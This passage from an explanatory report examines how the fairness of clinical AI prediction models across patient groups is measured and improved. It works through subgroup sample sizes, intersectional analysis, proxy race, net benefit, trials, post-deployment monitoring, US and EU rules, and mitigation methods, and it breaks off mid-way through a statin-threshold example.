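Even these sample sizes are low, because the margin is wide. If a model finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.80, which is the lower limit. Watson and colleagues think such a model would probably be unacceptable. If the model had to find at least 90 cancers in the second group, the lower limit would rise to about 0.95, and researchers would need many more patients.

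The result also depends on whether researchers count cases found or cases missed. If a model has a sensitivity of 75% in one group and 90% in the other, the ratio is 0.83, within the margin. The same model misses 25% of cases in the first group and 10% in the second, a ratio of 2.5, far outside the margin.

One example is a comparison of lung cancer models in 1,465 patients, of whom 6.1% (about 89 people) had Asian ancestry. Only about 22 of those 89 would have the mutation that the models were meant to detect. The data could confirm equal specificity, but with so few mutation carriers, they were unlikely to confirm equal sensitivity.

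Patients with unusual characteristics also get less certain risk estimates. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* considers a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, for which the usual criteria give a minimum of 453 participants. With 453, patients who have a rare combination of risk factors and a true risk of 49% would have an uncertainty interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing everyone's interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 participants. The extra precision would hardly matter for the patients with a 49% risk, because their whole interval is already above the risk of about 6% at which doctors would start preventive treatment. It would matter much more for a small group whose risks lie near that threshold.

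### Many subgroups, many false alarms

Roy and colleagues tested 16 diseases across 15 patient attributes, or 240 comparisons. Even if no disparities existed, a 5% significance level would produce about 12 false alarms. They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with a threshold of 5% × *k*/240. Researchers find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then report every result up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported disparities should then be false. The correction also makes real disparities harder to detect, especially in small groups.

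*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) separates exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance and account for other factors that affect performance. The researchers consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. If one of 240 comparisons shows a surprising gap, that is weak evidence that the model is unfair to the group, but a good reason to collect new data on it.

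A fixed cutoff is a poor test of unfairness because it ignores group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule that treats any gap above 20 points as unfair applies the same standard to a group of 10 as to a group of 10,000. Multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population gives size too much influence. A 30-point gap in a group that makes up 1% of patients would count as 0.3 points, so even severe unfairness to a small group would look negligible.

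Ferrara and colleagues instead calculate how large a group must be for any result to show that a model disadvantages it. Suppose a model offers 10% of all patients a place in a care program. If nobody in a group gets a place, their method can find a disparity only if the group has at least 35 people. In a smaller group, the lack of offers could plausibly be due to chance.

### Older Black women, and other intersectional groups

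Checking one attribute at a time can miss a disparity. Suppose that 100 older patients in each of four groups have a condition, and that the model finds 70 of the cases among Black women, 90 among Black men, 90 among White women and 70 among White men. Sensitivity is 80% for both women and men, and 80% for both Black and White patients. Only an intersectional comparison, which considers race and sex together, shows that the model misses three times as many cases among Black women as among Black men.

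But intersectional groups quickly become small as more attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used test data on 5,000 people with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 people. Analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category, where good results for one group can hide bad results for another.

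Partial pooling keeps the small groups separate but lets each estimate borrow information from other patients. In its simplest form:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own result + (1 − *w*) × overall result, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

The constant *k* is larger when groups tend to perform alike. Suppose that *k* is 20, overall sensitivity is 80% and the model finds three of six cases in one group. The group's measured sensitivity is 50%, but the pooled estimate is 73% because six cases provide little evidence. If the model found 300 of 600 cases, the pooled estimate would be 51%.

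Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version. Their estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, can draw on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. This method was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for the smallest groups. Statisticians use similar methods for subgroups in drug trials, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance has proposed them.

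Pooling can hide poor performance in the patients an audit is meant to protect. If the model really finds only half of the cases in the group of six, the pooled figure of 73% makes its failure look much milder. Evaluators should therefore also publish the raw counts and treat a poor raw result as a reason to find more patients from that group.

### When group membership is missing or estimated

An audit can compare only the groups that somebody recorded. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Two-thirds compared the sexes and 64% compared races or ethnicities, but only 8% compared types of insurance and 7% incomes. The researchers also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, and from these interviews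 identified 11 groups at risk of unfair treatment, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness.

Even race, which many audits include, has no standard categories. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a study that found 14 different racial classification schemes in 60 papers from a leading fairness conference, none of which matched the US Census. They also cite evidence that a small change in definitions can double a measured disparity. Leaving out patients with missing data can also hide a problem. For example, excluding patients of unknown ethnicity would hide the lower AUROC of Epic's deterioration index in that group.

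When race is missing, analysts sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and a random 20% of the cases assigned to each group belong to the other. The measured sensitivities would be 86% and 74%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 12. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the same kind of mixing in regression analyses, where the estimate for one group becomes a weighted blend of several groups' results.

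Real errors are not random, and they can exaggerate a gap as well as shrink it. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018) tested two methods of measuring disparity on mortgage applications, using location to estimate race. The first assigned people to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a cutoff, and it generally overstated the disparity. This can happen because the method selects minority applicants from the neighborhoods where they are most concentrated, and those neighborhoods may have disadvantages of their own. The second counted each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. It tended to understate the disparity because it treats everyone in a neighborhood alike and so misses differences between neighbors of different races.

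*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes more generally that proxies alone usually cannot establish how large a disparity is. An estimate based on proxies can justify asking patients to report their own race, but it cannot replace their answers.

### Why the best possible model performs unequally

A gap between groups can remain even when samples are large, records are complete, labels are accurate, and nobody could build a better model from the same inputs. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study a hypothetical best model, which gives each patient the true probability of the condition among people with the same recorded inputs.

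Suppose a condition affects 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers in every group. The model estimates these risks exactly and flags anyone with a risk of at least 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers, all flagged | 500 (200 have the condition) | 200 (80 have the condition) |
| Non-smokers, none flagged | 500 (50 have the condition) | 800 (80 have the condition) |
| Sensitivity | 200 of 250, or 80% | 80 of 160, or 50% |

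As in the earlier example with two levels of risk, the model is perfectly calibrated but its sensitivity differs between the groups, because a larger share of group B's cases are people with a low estimated risk.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how groups can differ. The last column of the table shows what researchers would have to hold constant for the best model to perform equally in every group.

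| Type of difference | What it means | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Risk factors are more common in one group but carry the same risk | The inputs |
| Outcome shift | The same risk factors carry a different risk, because of an unrecorded cause | The risk estimate, if the model uses group membership |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | The label, if the model does not use group membership |
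| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | The risk estimate, if the model uses group membership |

Using the best model does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of these cases. It guarantees equal sensitivity and false positive rates only under label shift, and only if the model ignores group membership. These findings agree with the incompatibility results described earlier and add a way to investigate a particular gap.

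### Checking whether risk factors explain a gap

The first remedy Pfohl and colleagues propose is weighted evaluation, which compares groups as if they had the same mix of patients. Group A is 50% smokers and group B is 20%. To give group A the same mix as group B, an analyst counts each smoker in group A as 0.4 of a person and each non-smoker as 1.6. With these weights, the model finds 200 × 0.4 = 80 cases and misses 50 × 1.6 = 80. Group A's weighted sensitivity is therefore 50%, the same as group B's, which means smoking accounts for the whole gap.

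Now suppose that many people in group B breathe harmful dust at work, and that this unrecorded exposure raises the risk for the group's non-smokers from 10% to 25%. A model that uses only smoking would estimate a 19% risk for all non-smokers, the average across both groups, and still would not flag them. It would find 80 of 280 cases in group B, a sensitivity of 29%. Group A's weighted sensitivity would still be 50%, so differences in smoking would not explain the remaining 21-point gap. Recording dust exposure could reveal which non-smokers need attention.

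A conditional independence test checks whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome among patients who are alike in some respect. It does not help in the first version of the example, where 10% of non-smokers in both groups have the condition, but it does in the second, where the figures are 10% and 25%. When there are dozens of inputs, analysts cannot compare every combination, so they can weight patients by the probability that someone with the same inputs belongs to the group, and then test whether the remaining gap differs from zero. To avoid giving a few unusual patients very large weights, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble each group, rather than reweighting one group to resemble another.

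Researchers can also compare calibration by checking whether patients with the same risk estimate have the same actual risk, regardless of group.

Simulations generally agreed with the theory. The researchers then predicted two outcomes from US census data. For public insurance coverage, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps in performance. For income, the other inputs explained more of the gaps. The experiments show that the method can separate the two situations, but because neither task was clinical, they do not show how often each occurs in hospitals.

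A model can be bad even when the gap between groups is explained. Suppose a badly built model flagged only the non-smokers in the first version of the example. Its sensitivity would be 20% in group A and 50% in group B, and weighting for smoking would again remove the entire gap. The method assumes that the model already fits the data well, so researchers should check for better models first. It also assumes that the labels are accurate and that accurate prediction serves every group. The last assumption is reasonable when higher-risk patients benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it.

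### How equal performance can hide a disparity

All of this applies when the data represent the patients the model will serve. If they do not, a model that performs equally well for both groups in the data can still perform unequally in practice.

In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues included 80% of the people without the condition from each group, but 50% of those with the condition from one group and only 25% from the other. Something similar could happen if the second group lived farther from the hospital that supplied the data. The people left out are missing from the data, unlike patients with missed diagnoses, who are wrongly recorded as healthy.

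In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people each have a true risk of 40%. In the first group, 20 people with the condition and 48 without it enter the data, so the risk appears to be 29%. In the second group, 10 people with the condition and 48 without it enter the data, so the risk appears to be 17%. The best model fitted to these data would give those two estimates and look perfectly calibrated in both groups. With a threshold of 20%, it would flag everyone in the first group and no one in the second, although their true risks are identical.

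Sensitivity can mislead in the same way. A model might find 80% of the cases among hospital patients in both groups. In group B, however, half of the people with the condition might never reach the hospital because their symptoms are less typical, and the model might find only 40% of those cases. The model's sensitivity in group B would then be 60% if the health service used it to screen the whole population.

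The effect of selection on a model's risk estimates depends on what determines who enters the data. If entry depends only on recorded inputs, group membership or both, the best model that uses group membership stays calibrated in the full population. If entry depends only on whether people have the condition, the estimates will be wrong, but a given estimate will still mean the same risk in every group. If entry depends on the condition together with group membership or the inputs, the same estimate may mean different risks in different groups. Selection can also change average measures of performance. If entry depends on the inputs, a model's sensitivity can differ between the data and the full population, because the mix of patients differs. If entry depends only on the condition, sensitivity stays the same but positive predictive value changes.

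Researchers cannot determine which of these situations applies from weighted evaluation or conditional independence tests, because both use the same incomplete data. To find out, they need to know how patients entered the dataset or test a sample of people outside it.

### Does explaining a gap excuse it?

Suppose a heart disease model misses more cases in a poor district, and analysts show that differences in smoking, blood pressure and diabetes account for the whole gap. The hospital could declare the model fair and do nothing, even though bad housing, low wages and poor access to care may have shaped those differences. Critics can fairly say that the adjustment treats an injustice as a technical detail. Matos and colleagues raise a related concern, that metrics scoring models against recorded outcomes can preserve the status quo in health care.

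But finding the cause of a gap does not justify it. In the smoking example, the 80 people in group B whom the model missed are just as ill after the weighting as before. The hospital has learned that it needs a test that can tell ill non-smokers from healthy ones. In the version with dust, it has learned to look for an unrecorded hazard. Pfohl and colleagues attribute many differences in patient mix to unequal social conditions, and they leave open when predicting unequal outcomes is morally justified.

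This reply is sound, but it depends on how people use the explanation. A hospital that publishes only the weighted comparison would report no gap in the smoking example. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using weighted comparisons alongside ordinary ones, so the hospital would still report the figures of 80% and 50%. Matos and colleagues also favor setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group. If a screening program required a sensitivity of at least 70%, the model would fail in group B even if smoking explained the whole gap.

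## How can the effect on care be measured, and not only the model?

A model can meet a minimum sensitivity in every group and still leave one group with worse care, because finding a patient is only the start. After the model estimates a risk, five things affect whether the patient's health improves:

1. The hospital's threshold determines whether the estimate produces a flag.
2. The service needs enough appointments, scanners or beds for the patients it flags.
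3. A clinician can act on the flag or override it.
4. The patient has to reach the appointment, which can take money, transport and time off work.
5. The treatment has to work, and it may work better for some patients than for others.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have early lung cancer, and a model flags 80 in each group. In the first group, 90% of flagged patients complete the follow-up scan that leads to treatment, and in the second, 60% do.

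patients treated = patients with the condition × sensitivity × share completing follow-up

This gives 72 treated patients in the first group and 48 in the second, even though equal opportunity holds exactly. A better model could not close the gap, because even if it found all 100 cancers in the second group, only 60 patients would reach treatment.

The percentages are invented, but the pattern has been observed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of medical imaging, cites a study in which non-White patients were less likely than White patients to complete the recommended follow-up after a scan happened to reveal a lung nodule.

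Some patients never enter this chain because their hospital has no model. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* points out that a model that performs equally well for everyone can still widen inequity if only well-resourced academic centers have it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 86% of US hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. In the 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were six percentage points less likely to use predictive AI, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. Lacking a model puts patients at a disadvantage only if the model would have helped them.

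### Net benefit

Net benefit weighs the cases a model finds against its false alarms, at the exchange rate the threshold implies. At a 10% threshold, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a case found:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the threshold, and *t*/(1 − *t*) is the odds at that threshold. In the earlier example, the model had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but prevalence was 20% in group A and 10% in group B. At a 10% threshold:

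group A: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 1/9 = 0.151

group B: 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.070

Using the model on 100 patients is therefore worth as much as finding about 15 cases in group A, or 7 in group B, with no false alarms. The gap arises because group B has half as many cases to find. Even a perfect model would score 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B, so the gap alone does not show that the model is unfair to group B. Matos and colleagues also describe a lower net benefit in groups with lower prevalence as expected.

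These figures compare the model with flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody would have a net benefit of 0.111 in group A and zero in group B, so compared with that policy the model adds 0.040 in group A and 0.070 in group B. The group that gains more from the model therefore depends on what clinicians would do without it.

Researchers who are unsure of the right threshold plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* plots separate curves for several groups, using a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Among patients who had taken opioids before, the model was useful over a narrower, higher range of thresholds. Prolonged use was more common in these patients, so treating all of them was already a reasonable policy at low thresholds.

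### Counting the illness a group starts with

Ordinary net benefit has an awkward property when researchers compare groups. A policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, even though it leaves more people ill where the disease is more common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, add the group's starting point and the effect of treatment:

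subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + *λ* × net benefit

The weight *λ* is 1 if treatment leaves a patient as well off as someone who never had the condition, and 0 if it is useless. A group scores 1 if nobody bears any burden from the condition and 0 if everybody has it and goes untreated. For groups A and B:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, nobody treated | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
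| Model, fully effective treatment (*λ* = 1) | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.019 |
| Model, half as effective treatment (*λ* = 0.5) | 0.876 | 0.935 | 0.059 |

The model seemed to favor group A when judged by ordinary net benefit. The table shows that group A starts with more illness and that the model narrows the difference, though how much it does so depends heavily on how well the treatment works.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research database. They predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, used a 15% risk threshold for offering a lifestyle program, and set *λ* to 0.58 because a trial of one such program had reduced new cases by 58%. With no program, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. With a model that included ethnicity, the scores rose to 9,808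 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap between the groups by 48 points, or about a ninth. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk. Their score was 32 points lower than with the model that included ethnicity, so they lost more than half of their gain.

They also simulated offering the program to a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off, because nearly all those chosen were false positives. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the worse-off group's score has risen.

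### When treatment effects differ or places run out

If a model is well calibrated in every group, using one threshold for everybody can maximize each group's net benefit. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues explain that this requires labels that are equally accurate in every group, a service with room for everyone above the threshold, and treatment whose benefits and harms depend on risk in the same way in every group. They tested the idea on models that guide statin prescribing, assuming that statins reduce everyone's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke by the same proportion, 27.5%.

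For a patient whose risk is 7.5%, a reduction of 27.5% is worth about 2.1 percentage points. A doctor who treats from 7.5% upward is in effect judging that the drug's harms and burdens are about as bad as 2.1 points of risk. In general:

threshold = harm of treatment / relative risk reduction

If statins worked half as well in some group, its members would need a risk of 15% to gain the same 2.1 points. A shared threshold of 7.5% would then lead some of them to take a drug that did them more harm than good. The subgroup formula allows each group its own *λ* and threshold, but trials often include too few minority patients to estimate them well.

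Poor follow-up has a similar effect. If patients who miss follow-up get neither the benefit nor the harm of a flag, completion rates of 90% in group A and 60% in group B would cut net benefit to 0.136 and 0.042, respectively.

A health service with enough places can choose the best policy for each group separately, but when places are scarce, giving one person a place means denying it to someone else. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this problem with a model for lung cancer screening in 480,488 people. At a risk threshold of 1.5%, the model selected 4.8% of them for a scan. The researchers then assumed that the service could scan only 3%, and compared ways of dividing the scans between the most deprived fifth of the population and everyone else.

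Moving from the division that was best overall to the one that was best for the most deprived fifth raised that group's score by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall score by 0.8. The overall figure includes the deprived group's gain, so if the fifths were equal in size, everyone else lost about 2 per 10,000 on average. Deciding whether that is a good trade takes a moral judgment as well as a calculation, though a service that bought more scanners would not have to make that choice.

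### Following each decision to its consequences

Anderson and colleagues argue that net benefit is still too close to the model's predictions, because it adds up gains and losses in a straight line and reduces care to a single choice. They instead build a decision tree, which lays out each choice and each chance event in order, and calculate:

expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

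The decision tree for UTICalc, a urinary tract infection calculator, includes whether to take a sample by catheter and whether to give antibiotics. It assumes that 10% of infections resist the antibiotic. Replacing race in the calculator did not significantly change the gap in expected utility.

Many individual decisions changed. Among 112 Black children in the test data, the new version recommended a catheter for 27 who would not have had one before and withdrew the recommendation for 7. Among 180 other children, it added 8 recommendations and withdrew 35. Yet average expected utility barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

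That result depends on the tree's cost-based values, which are hard to defend. They are based on prices such as $900 for a basic emergency visit and $4 for antibiotics. A child with a missed infection therefore costs $904 more, for a second visit and the drug, than a healthy child who goes home untested. The values leave out the child's pain and any kidney damage. The researchers also had to remove the option of giving antibiotics without a test, because it would always have scored best under their values. They tested for differences using samples of 100 children rather than all 292, which makes a real change harder to detect.

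Expected utility is a better target than sensitivity, but its reliability depends on the values used to calculate it. A future decision tree could base those values on children's recoveries and parents' views of how bad each outcome is, instead of on bills.

### Equal performance or a minimum for every group

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models. One has a sensitivity of 92% in group A and 84% in group B, and the other has 78% in both, with the same false positive rates. The second model scores better on a parity metric, even though it finds fewer cases in each group. Only the first would meet a minimum sensitivity of 80% in each group.

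Matos and colleagues favor minimum standards based on clinical relevance and known health disparities. They note that a 0.10 gap in AUROC between two groups can mean something different when the scores are 0.90 and 0.80 than when they are 0.70 and 0.60. In the second case, both groups may need a better model, which closing the gap would not provide.

A minimum standard also has weaknesses. A model that scores 99% in one group and 80% in the other meets a minimum of 80%, even if a little work would help the second group. If a model fails the standard in only one group, the hospital must decide whether to withhold it from everyone, from that group, or from nobody, and each choice can do harm. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model meets the standard in a given group. If it finds 85 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 91%, so the true rate could be below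 80%.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *RISED* that the usual reporting guidelines list what a study must disclose without setting numerical thresholds that a model must meet. They propose tests that end in a pass, a fail or "inconclusive". On 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, their model failed because its AUROC differed by 0.262 between subgroups. This test limits only the size of the gap, so a model that performed equally poorly for every group could pass. A hospital would also need to set a minimum level of performance for each group.

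### Trials and controlled comparisons

These calculations do not measure what happens to patients. The most direct way to measure that is a randomized trial that estimates the effect of using the model for each group separately. Researchers often randomize whole clinics, because a doctor who has learned from a model's flags cannot easily ignore that knowledge when treating patients without the model.

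Suppose timely treatment rises from 50% to 60% in group A when clinics use the model, and from 40% to 55% in group B. The effect is 10 points in group A and 15 in group B, so the model narrows the gap between the groups by 5 points. Detecting this difference between effects takes a large trial. If the groups are equal in size, it takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

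Few trials come close to this. By the early 2020s, researchers had published at least 41 randomized trials of medical machine learning. Only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity, which is needed to calculate effects by race. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reviews 31 trials published from 2017 to 2025. More than two-thirds found a significant effect on their main outcome, but that outcome was mostly a step in care rather than a change in health, and follow-up was short.

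When a trial is impossible, researchers can compare care before and after clinics adopt a model, using clinics without it as controls. If the gap in treatment between patient groups falls from 20 points to 12 in clinics that adopt the model and from 20 to 17 in those that don't, the model appears to have narrowed the gap by 5 points, not 8. This assumes that the gap would have followed the same trend in both sets of clinics without the model. A controlled interrupted time series makes this assumption easier to check by measuring the gap many times before the change. Research on kidney transplants has measured how a change of formula affected patients' waiting times, but such work is rare elsewhere. In general practice, studies of AI triage almost never use controlled time series or trials that randomize clinics, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care*.

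Most research does not even compare groups. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that 8 of 121 studies formally reported on equity in performance, and *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review in which 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support included any equity analysis. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* sensibly treats performance as unknown when such results are missing, since their absence is not evidence of harm.

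### Monitoring after deployment

A model that is fair when a hospital installs it may not stay fair, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Matos and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used 2013 data to build models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans, then followed the models' performance for a decade. The pneumonia model's accuracy declined more for Black patients than for White patients, so the gap between them grew. A single check in 2013 would have missed this change, although part of it may not reflect the model, because accuracy also depends on how common pneumonia is in each group.

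Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check at least some of their models. In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% had evaluated at least some models for bias, and another 21% did not know whether they had. The share that had evaluated all or most models for bias was 57%, up from 44% a year earlier. After installation, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some models, and 58% had done so for all or most. The survey did not establish whether that monitoring compared groups, or whether anyone acted on the results. *AI Triage in Primary Care* found that few published studies report tracking subgroup performance once a tool is in use.

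Monitoring a model's accuracy can also mislead when its flags lead to treatment that prevents the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 100 hospital patients in each of two groups would deteriorate without extra care, and the model flags 80 in each. Prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the flagged patients in group A but only 20 in group B, where help arrives later. The records then show 60 deteriorations in group A, 40 of them flagged, and 80 in group B, 60 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity is 67% in group A and 75% in group B, so the model seems to serve group B better, even though half as many deteriorations were prevented there. Hospitals therefore need to track how quickly each group gets help after a flag and what happens to the patients, as well as the model's error rates.

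### What guidelines and laws require

The TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline has 27 items, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 under which developers should consider underserved groups. Among other things, developers should describe known health inequalities, explain any steps they took to make the model fair, and report its performance in important subgroups. The international STANDING Together recommendations focus on data. Those who compile datasets should say which groups are included or missing and describe any known biases, and developers should test their models in groups at risk of harm. Matos and colleagues find both guidelines cautious and unspecific about fairness, and neither is legally binding.

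US law puts separate duties on those who sell models and those who use them. HTI-1, a federal rule finalized in late 2023, covers developers of certified health record software. They must disclose 31 facts about how each AI tool was built, tested and maintained, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these facts, including the training data, unsuitable uses, and whether the tool uses demographic or social information. The California Attorney General (2026) likened this disclosure, or "model card", to a nutrition label.

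The proposed HTI-5 rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the federal office's 60 certification criteria and the entire model card requirement, which the office itself wrote. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that this change would take effect as soon as the rule became final. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal was still pending in August 2026, and the disclosures remain mandatory until a final rule removes them.

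HTI-5 would also reduce the data available for audits. Holland & Knight (2026) report that record software would no longer have to support fields for sexual orientation, gender identity or the "sex parameter for clinical use", which clinicians use to choose the sex-specific ranges that suit a patient. Hospitals could still collect this information, but fewer systems might record it in a standard form.

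Hospitals and other users have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programs. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patients. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, users must take steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. A court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remains in force. The duty to search for risky tools covers those whose inputs measure a protected characteristic such as race. A hospital could complete that search and still miss the care-management model, because the harm came from using cost as the label.

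The EU's AI Act is broader. It treats much of the AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that high-risk systems must meet requirements for a formal conformity assessment, transparency and human oversight. Developers must also examine their data for bias. Under the Act's original timetable, these obligations do not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027. Neither the US rules nor the EU Act sets a maximum gap between groups or requires proof that a model improves those groups' health.

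Because federal requirements are narrowing, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, urges hospital leaders to demand the same information from vendors. The paper includes a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses. A large hospital system may have enough bargaining power to insist. Independent hospitals probably have less, and Chang and colleagues found that they were already less likely to check their models for bias.

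## What happens when a model is changed to satisfy a fairness metric?

A developer who finds a gap between groups can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's output. Any of these changes can shrink the gap, but sometimes they do so only by making the model worse for everyone.

### Three places to intervene

Reweighing changes the data by counting some records more heavily, so that the label becomes equally common in every group:

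weight = expected number of records / actual number of records

The expected number is how many patients the data would contain with a given group and label if the two were unrelated. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, 200 of 1,000 patients in group A had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 100 of 1,000 in group B. The expected number of diagnosed patients is 150 in each group, so each diagnosed patient counts as 0.75 patients in group A and 1.5 in group B.

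In the study of postpartum depression among women on Medicaid, reweighing cut the difference in sensitivity from 19 percentage points to 2, according to the review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. These figures rely on recorded diagnoses, so the real improvement is uncertain.

A fairness penalty changes the training. Instead of minimizing prediction error alone, the developer minimizes:

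average prediction error + *λ* × difference between groups

The developer chooses *λ*, the strength of the penalty. Suppose one candidate model has an error of 0.30 and a difference of 0.04, and another has an error of 0.31 and a difference of 0.01. With *λ* at 0, the first model is preferred because its error is lower. With *λ* at 1, error plus penalty is 0.34 for the first model and 0.32 for the second, so the second is preferred.

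The third option leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its thresholds. Suppose that at a threshold of 10%, a model finds 80% of cases in group A and 70% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 6% might raise its sensitivity to 80%. But the model would then flag patients with a 7% risk in group B but not in group A. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms in group B. A separate threshold for each group can equalize sensitivity or the false positive rate, but seldom both. Equalized odds requires both, so the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed may have to decide partly at random whether to flag some patients, which would be hard to explain to a patient.

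Developers can also correct the risk estimates themselves, which is called recalibration. A common version, Platt scaling, uses this formula:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

Developers choose *a* and *b* to make the estimates match observed frequencies. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.69, the correction doubles everyone's odds, so an estimate of 10% becomes 18%. Group recalibration fits a separate *a* and *b* for each group.

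In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) tried methods of all three kinds on models that predict whether people taking medication for opioid addiction will stay in treatment. The original models overestimated the chance that Black patients would stop early and the chance that older patients would stay longer than 180 days. The methods reduced particular gaps between groups, but often increased errors for other groups or worsened overall performance.

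### Statins and the 7.5% threshold

A 2022 experiment on heart disease shows how changing a model to satisfy a fairness metric can affect treatment. US guidelines at the time told doctors to consider a statin for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke was above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin above 20%. *The Meaning of Thresholds* (Foryciarz, 2021), a supplement to the experiment, explains that an expert committee chose 7.5% using evidence from trials. At that risk, the heart attacks and strokes prevented by statins would outnumber the new cases of diabetes they caused. The committee assumed that statins reduce risk by a similar proportion in every group.

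The threshold works as intended only if the risk estimates are accurate. If people with an actual risk of 4% receive an estimate of 7.5%, doctors who follow the guideline are in effect using a threshold of 4%.

Foryciarz and colleagues used data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running US heart studies. None had a history of heart disease or was taking statins when the studies began. The researchers compared three versions of a risk model across Black women, Black men, and women and men of all other races. The unconstrained version aimed only to predict risk accurately, and its inputs included race and sex. The second recalibrated those predictions separately for each group. The third added a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates at the two thresholds, to bring the model closer to equalized odds.

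The table shows the actual risk among people whose estimate was exactly at a threshold, averaged over the whole test group.

| | Unconstrained | Group-recalibrated | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at an estimate of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
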